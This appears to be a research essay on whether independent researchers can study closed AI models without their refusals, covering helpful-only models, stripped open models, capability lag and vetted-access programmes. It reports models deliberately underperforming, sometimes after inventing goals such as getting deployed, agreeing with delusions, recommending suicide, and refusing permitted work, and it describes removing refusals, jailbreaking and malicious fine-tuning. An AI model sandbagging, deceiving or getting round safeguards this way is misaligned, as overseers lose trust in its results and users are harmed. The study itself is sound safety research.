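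Agreement with delusions remained common, even though the training specifically targeted it. The models trained on documents also deliberately underperformed more than both the ordinary models and the researchers' other helpful-only models. They occasionally did so when nobody had given them a goal, after inventing one such as getting deployed. They also still sometimes described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants.

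Helpful-only training also made the models colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, ordinary models almost always offered sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models only answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the warmth.

An outsider with an open model could copy this training and probably get a better research tool than a ready-made abliterated model. But the training takes more work than running a free tool for ten minutes, and the researchers had to specify most of the improvements they wanted. For example, training a model to obey an instruction to refuse didn't stop it from agreeing with delusions.

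### The developers' versions are flawed too

These results make it hard to assume that a developer's helpful-only model gives more accurate test results than a stripped model. Sonnet 4.5's remaining refusals could lower its test scores. Opus 4.5 could also underperform on a long task if the instructions happened to include a conflicting goal, although the researchers showed this underperformance only with arithmetic.

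A helpful-only model that agrees with users' delusions could distort a test of how much a model helps novices. A novice with a bad laboratory plan needs to be told what is wrong with it. A helpful-only model that goes along with whatever the user believes might help that novice less than a jailbroken copy of the public model would, and the company would then underestimate the risk.

OpenAI had found similar problems in its own models in 2025. Its researchers removed safety-related questions and refusals from GPT-4o's post-training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every query. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked ordinary questions about problems in their lives, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions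 for dangerous activities.

The misalignment was mild in that it was confined to a few subjects, and OpenAI's researchers found no general malice across the questions. But further training on some harmless human-written data raised the misalignment score to as much as three times its original level, with the bad answers still mostly of the same kinds. Anyone using such a model to study the effects of new training would have to compare the result with the original helpful-only model, or they might blame the new training for faults that were already there.

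OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini without any safety data, but this version still refused requests in some areas. In those areas, it was often easier to jailbreak than the ordinary version.

The same paper suggests when a helpful-only starting point matters. When the researchers trained models on examples of bad advice, the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. An independent researcher may therefore not need a helpful-only model to study training on bad examples, but using an ordinary model to study reinforcement learning could lead them to underestimate the misalignment.

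Both OpenAI models are now old, and developers may have become better at making helpful-only versions. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies publish little about how these versions behave apart from their scores on dangerous tasks.

### How far open models trail

Even an open model completely stripped of its safeguards may be less capable than a closed one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

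UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

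Newer estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page are at the longer end of that range. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, it put GLM-5.3, then the top open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
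| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI based this figure on release dates. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew during 2026. UK AISI's own measurements suggest that the gap in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

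Test set-up also affects the results. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its maths tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch AI and CAISI both test coding with simple standard tools, although developers train their models to work inside more elaborate ones such as Claude Code. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

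None of these estimates compares a stripped open model with a helpful-only closed one. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left every model's trained refusals in place. If the closed models refused some tasks, their lead over GLM-5.2 was larger than CAISI measured.

### Why a short lag doesn't settle the matter

The size of the gap varies widely by task, which an average would obscure. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. A chemist studying models' textbook knowledge could therefore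 use GLM-5.2 as a substitute, but someone studying cyberattacks would greatly underestimate what frontier models can do.

Some differences between open and closed models are closer to differences in kind than in degree. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an attack that lets the attacker run any code. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. Zero out of 41 would be unlikely if Kimi K3's true success rate were above about 7%. A researcher using Kimi K3 to study how often models produce such attacks, or what the attacks look like, would have had no successful attacks to examine.

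The gap is less clear-cut on long tasks. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A lag measured in months is also hard to interpret, because the same difference in ability can look like four months or more than eight, depending on how quickly the best closed models were improving at the time. Epoch AI gives its four-month lag as 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

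Two models with the same benchmark score can behave differently, which is a more basic problem. The helpful-only study found this among three models that Anthropic made within about six months. Sonnet 4 complied but was sometimes misaligned, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused or expressed regret after complying, and Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose. One model's behavior would have been a poor guide to the others'. Even if open models fully caught up on benchmarks, there is no reason to expect a Qwen or GLM model to be a better guide to Opus 4.5 than Sonnet 4.5 is.

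A stripped open model's success at a dangerous task is better evidence of what closed models can do than its failure is. If it can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the best closed models, which are usually more capable, could probably do the same if their safeguards failed. If it can't, the closed models still might. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. That finding is useful evidence about stronger models too. Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution was not, because closed models were already achieving it.

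### What it takes to get the most out of an open model

Removing a model's refusals takes little work, but drawing out its full ability may take more. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss illustrates this difference. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to estimate its worst-case risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

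For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. This goes well beyond training a model not to refuse, because the model practises the dangerous tasks and learns from its successes.

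The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but didn't substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

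OpenAI retrained gpt-oss with what it calls its "field-leading training stack" and didn't release the retrained versions. Outsiders reviewed the method but didn't repeat the experiment, so there is no independent evidence of how much another team could have got out of the same model. A university group could remove the model's refusals through abliteration and run the same biology questions, but a low score could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the group lacked the means to bring it out.

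Because OpenAI made both models, the experiment also directly tests whether an open model can substitute for a closed one. Even with OpenAI's resources behind it, gpt-oss fell short of o3, which was released nearly four months earlier. Anyone who had used gpt-oss to estimate o3's capabilities in these two fields would have underestimated them.

Plenty of useful research needs much less than this. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. A small group can afford tests like these. They show what a model can do with modest effort, which may be enough to estimate what a typical criminal could do with it. Estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires the expensive retraining.

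### Which questions the substitute can answer

A safety-stripped open model is most useful for research on that open model itself and least useful for answering questions about a particular closed model.

| Research question | How well a stripped open model serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent refusal internally, and how easily can someone remove it? | Well | The researcher needs the parameters. Other models may still work differently. |
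| What could an ordinary criminal do with this open model? | Well | The criminal would use the same stripped model. |
| Do safety measures added during pretraining survive abliteration? | Well | The researcher can compare open models that had different pretraining. |
| Can a filter recognise common kinds of harmful answer? | Well | A stripped model can write the examples, though a stronger model's answers may be harder to recognise. |
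| What side effects does training a model to comply have? | Partly | Similar faults appear in Claude and Qwen, but how severe they are depends on the model and the training examples. |
| How does training on bad advice spread to other behaviour? | Partly | The effect occurs with and without safety training, but its size can depend on the starting model. |
| What could a well-funded attacker do with this open model? | Partly | The model is the right one, but few outsiders can afford the retraining. |
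| Could the best closed models help with a biological or cyber attack? | Partly | A success suggests that stronger models could do it too. A failure says little. |
| How capable is a particular closed model without its refusals? | Not at all | Open models have different strengths, and a lag in months can't be converted into a score on a given task. |
| Are a company's published helpful-only results correct? | Not at all | Checking them requires the version that the company tested. |
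| Would a particular closed model deceive its users or sabotage its work? | Not at all | Even closely related models behave differently. The released model is the one to test, and a helpful-only version may not match it either. |

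## Whether vetted-access programmes can serve independent researchers

To learn what a closed model could do without its refusals, a researcher needs some version of that model. Vetted-access programmes might provide one, but companies designed the main programmes for people who defend computer systems or fight disease, so someone who wants to study the model itself may not qualify.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers

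OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the company offered in May. The public got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted security professionals got the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their work. A small group defending critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the least.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in web software. When a user asked for code to exploit the flaw, the standard model refused and the vetted-access version wrote the code. When the user asked for an attack on a live server, the vetted-access version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for the attack and tried it on a test system.

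GPT-5.5-Cyber partly resembles a helpful-only model, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and didn't expect it to be much more capable. But it was more permissive only about cybersecurity, and OpenAI said its safeguards would still block malicious work such as stealing passwords, deploying malware, hiding in a hacked system or attacking other people's systems.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the filters around OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gave access to models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version responded to requests for advanced hacking, such as getting around a login system.

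| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Without the filters, Sol still refused 98% of these requests. Blue helps more with ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover. But a researcher who joined Blue to measure Sol's most dangerous hacking abilities would be hardly better off than a member of the public.

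Red also doesn't cleanly measure what Sol could do without refusals, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain hacking tasks as well as to refuse less. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one test of finding and reporting software flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter reports.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and Blue members would follow. The testers included the US government and some companies that OpenAI declined to name to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, Blue members still had the standard safeguards on Astra at the end of November, unless their organisation had approval for Red. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red in every case.

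In August, OpenAI described both the Blue and Red tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as exceptions. Without an exception, a researcher working alone can therefore get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but not on Astra.

The least restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, is even harder to access. OpenAI released it on 5 November to selected Red customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*), and an organisation needs separate approval to use it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so testing it would also be a poor way to learn what Astra can do.

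### Anthropic's move towards individuals

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* called Anthropic's approach more restrictive than OpenAI's tiers.

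In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic said that in later rounds it would prioritise more infrastructure providers, open-source software maintainers and "safety testers", who could include people who study the model itself. In August, Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available in its Claude Security product (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

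The biggest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its verification scheme for security professionals into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest. The lowest tier is open to individuals, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions independent researchers by name. Applicants need a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of suitable security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Every tier includes the Mythos models, which six months earlier had been limited to about 50 chosen organisations.

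| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research, with reduced refusals on newer models and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware and checking software flaws |
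| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and developing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but the middle tier may be hard for them to join. The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on whether the applicant is a company's own attack team, a testing firm or a government team. A university laboratory that studies attacks without carrying them out for anyone doesn't fit any of these categories well. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

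Neither company promises a model that never refuses. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked, and OpenAI says Daybreak doesn't remove all safeguards.

### Publishing results and losing access

Members of these programmes seem freer to publish than contracted evaluators, at least about the software they examine. Anthropic's lowest tier covers coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw before making it public. An attack team applying for the middle tier can use its published research as evidence.

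Whether members may publish findings about GPT-5.6-Cyber is less clear. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak has no rule on it, though members also accept other terms. OpenAI's published agreements with testers treat outputs as confidential if they come from a version that isn't available to the general public. That would include GPT-5.6-Cyber's outputs, but those agreements may not apply to customers.

Access is also easy to lose. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after releasing it. Nobody outside OpenAI will then be able to repeat an experiment on that model. Until that date, only customers who already had approval can use it.

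Governments can also restrict access. In June, Anthropic paused everyone's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a White House directive banned foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). A foreign doctoral student at an American university would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep the models running for US citizens.

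### Studying the model instead of using it

A psychologist who wants to know how helpful-only training changes a model's character would have no good grounds for joining any of these tiers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to defensive security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. In reviewing applications, it considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Even if the psychologist were admitted, the model's only change would be a greater willingness to discuss hacking.

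A computer scientist who studies how AI agents behave during cyberattacks has a better chance. They could build a small network of their own, have the model attack it, and record whether the model cheated or strayed outside the network. This would arguably respect the rule about ownership. Daybreak would also suit some experiments because users can switch it on or off for each request. A researcher could send GPT-6 Sol the same 500 security questions with Daybreak on and off, then compare the answers. But the aim would be to learn about the model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would approve that as defensive work.

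Privacy could be a problem for independent researchers. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI doesn't include zero-data retention with Daybreak. A researcher with a secret set of test questions would have to trust the company not to train on them.

Many of the defenders these programmes are for had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers using stripped open models. If these researchers are right, some people who have passed a company's checks will still want a stripped model.

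The programmes weaken one argument for keeping access narrow, that companies don't have the staff to vet hundreds of academics. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and Anthropic expects to process an individual's application in two days. These companies could probably check a psychologist's identity as quickly as a security professional's. Deciding whether the psychologist's project needed a helpful-only model would take longer, and sharing that model would be riskier than sharing one with relaxed rules in a single field. But a company could start with versions that answer everything except questions about weapons and hacking, which would be enough for much research on a model's character.

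### Programmes for biologists

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is more open to academics. It gives approved teams sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, so they can build defences against natural or engineered diseases. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites academic and non-profit teams anywhere to apply. Suitable projects include modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. One of the first users, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on DNA screening.

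OpenAI separately gives selected government and allied partners access to GPT-Rosalind. Other early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments for new biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines.

A university team designing a better outbreak warning system could reasonably apply. A team that wanted to find out whether GPT-Rosalind could help a terrorist would find it harder to qualify, because it would be testing the model rather than using it to build a defence. OpenAI also didn't specify in its announcement which questions GPT-Rosalind answers that the public models refuse, so it is hard to judge how much extra access the programme gives.

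Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers vetted customers "a less restricted version" of its services. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can get in the way of useful research. But the programme is only for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI and whose biosafety and security controls it has reviewed, so a researcher without an institution can't qualify.

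Anthropic's grants for research on rare diseases paid for the use of generally available models, and the company said projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. An exemption may not help much if the model itself refuses, as the results for Daybreak Blue show. Another scheme, AI for Science, gives researchers free API credits (Anthropic). These help researchers who can't afford to run thousands of prompts, but they don't make the model less likely to refuse.

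### Fellowships and retraining

Anthropic's Fellows programme has let people research helpful-only models themselves. Fellows and their colleagues tested three helpful-only Claude models for *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* and published a list of faults. This is good evidence that a company can lend such models for basic research and allow critical results to be published.

The researchers couldn't share everything, though. A reader asked online about the experiment in which harmful answers from three models caused different amounts of misalignment. One researcher replied that they didn't think they were supposed to explain exactly how the team had obtained the answers. They did say that all the answers had been judged harmful and that the sources included both helpful-only models and jailbroken ordinary ones.

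The missing details may matter. The reader had spent a week on similar experiments and found that training on eager, obedient answers caused much more misalignment than training on neutral ones, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from these experiments. A difference in tone might explain the fellows' result, but an outside team can't check this without the data.

A fellowship also doesn't make its members independent of Anthropic, which chooses them and provides the models. Someone with no connection to the company who doubts the results can repeat the work on Qwen but not on the helpful-only Claude models.

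In principle, an outsider could make a substitute for those models by retraining a closed model through its developer's interface. FAR.AI's researchers removed most of the refusals from several Llama models with just 51 harmful examples. If a company let a researcher upload similar examples, the retrained model would keep its original knowledge, and its parameters would stay on the company's servers. It would probably also have some of the side effects the fellows found, so it wouldn't be identical to the company's helpful-only version.

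The company can inspect the examples a researcher submits for retraining and reject them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) mentions custom retraining as a privilege that some evaluators may receive. But no company told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outsiders a way to retrain its flagship model without safety checks. A researcher who disguised the examples to get them past inspection would risk a ban.

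### The safe-harbour proposal

In 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney for protection when they test a model's safety without permission. They wrote that rules meant to stop misuse were also holding back independent research. The researchers feared bans or lawsuits for such testing, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site citing the Washington Post.

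The letter called for a legal and technical safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue someone for good-faith research, even if it breaks the usual terms of use. A technical one protects the researcher's account from suspension. Longpre and colleagues argued for both in a paper the same year.

The vetted-access programmes now provide some of this protection. An approved bug hunter can ask Claude to help confirm a software flaw without Anthropic's monitoring flagging the request as suspected criminal activity. OpenAI went further for UK AISI by switching off its account bans during the biosecurity tests. But these protections go to people the companies have approved in advance, whereas the letter's signatories were worried about researchers without permission.

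A safe harbour would let a researcher try to jailbreak the public version without fear of losing their account, but the model would still refuse when asked directly, and jailbroken answers may be worse than a helpful-only model's.

Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't always help. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test in 2025 in which an independent researcher asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful questions, given with some context, as safe questions of similar length and difficulty. The researcher ran the test three times. Adding the words "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete or poor answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

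This test used one phrase and one task, and all four models are now old. In Tech Against Terrorism's larger test, claiming to be a safety researcher helped a little. In both tests, the model could not verify the claim. If a programme verifies the researcher's identity, the company can change the safeguards on their account, so the model doesn't have to rely on the claim.

### Testing a model without sharing secrets

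Bucknall and colleagues consider a different arrangement, in which an outsider tests a closed model without either side learning the other's secrets. They argue that most proposals for safer access protect only the company, although evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions.

They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner wants to keep private something the evaluator needs, and the evaluator wants to keep private something the owner needs. For example, the owner wants to protect a helpful-only model that the evaluator needs to use. The owner needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and may want to watch the test, but watching would reveal the evaluator's private questions.

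Evaluators already withhold some test questions to keep them from leaking. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, didn't use their most secret questions on OpenAI's o3 because the questions would have passed through OpenAI's servers. The test's makers used a "semi-private" set instead and accepted some risk of a leak.

One solution is a trusted intermediary that can see everything and tells companies and researchers only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on a competent, unbiased intermediary.

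Cryptography could replace some of that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, so a company could prove facts about its model while keeping the parameters secret. Existing work on such audits protects the model but assumes that its owner can see the whole test. When they wrote their paper, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that a company wasn't recording what an evaluator typed.

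The third option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The company would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Researchers have demonstrated this on a small scale, but their version could run only benchmarks, and it let the evaluator see the model's architecture, which companies like to keep secret.

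So much privacy may also make audits less effective. After METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could give much of this help by providing deeper access and more information. Evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but their results would be more independent.

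Hiding the questions also makes misuse of a helpful-only model harder to catch, but an enclave that returned only scores would avoid most of this danger. A university biologist could submit 200 sealed questions and learn that the helpful-only version got 140 right, without seeing any dangerous answers. This would let independent researchers check a company's published results, which they can't do with an open model stripped of its safeguards. Scoring would work only for questions that a program could grade reliably, and researchers who needed to read the answers would still need ordinary access.

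Companies are working on a related problem for their business customers, who also don't want an AI developer keeping their data. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic had not made this generally available by early December.
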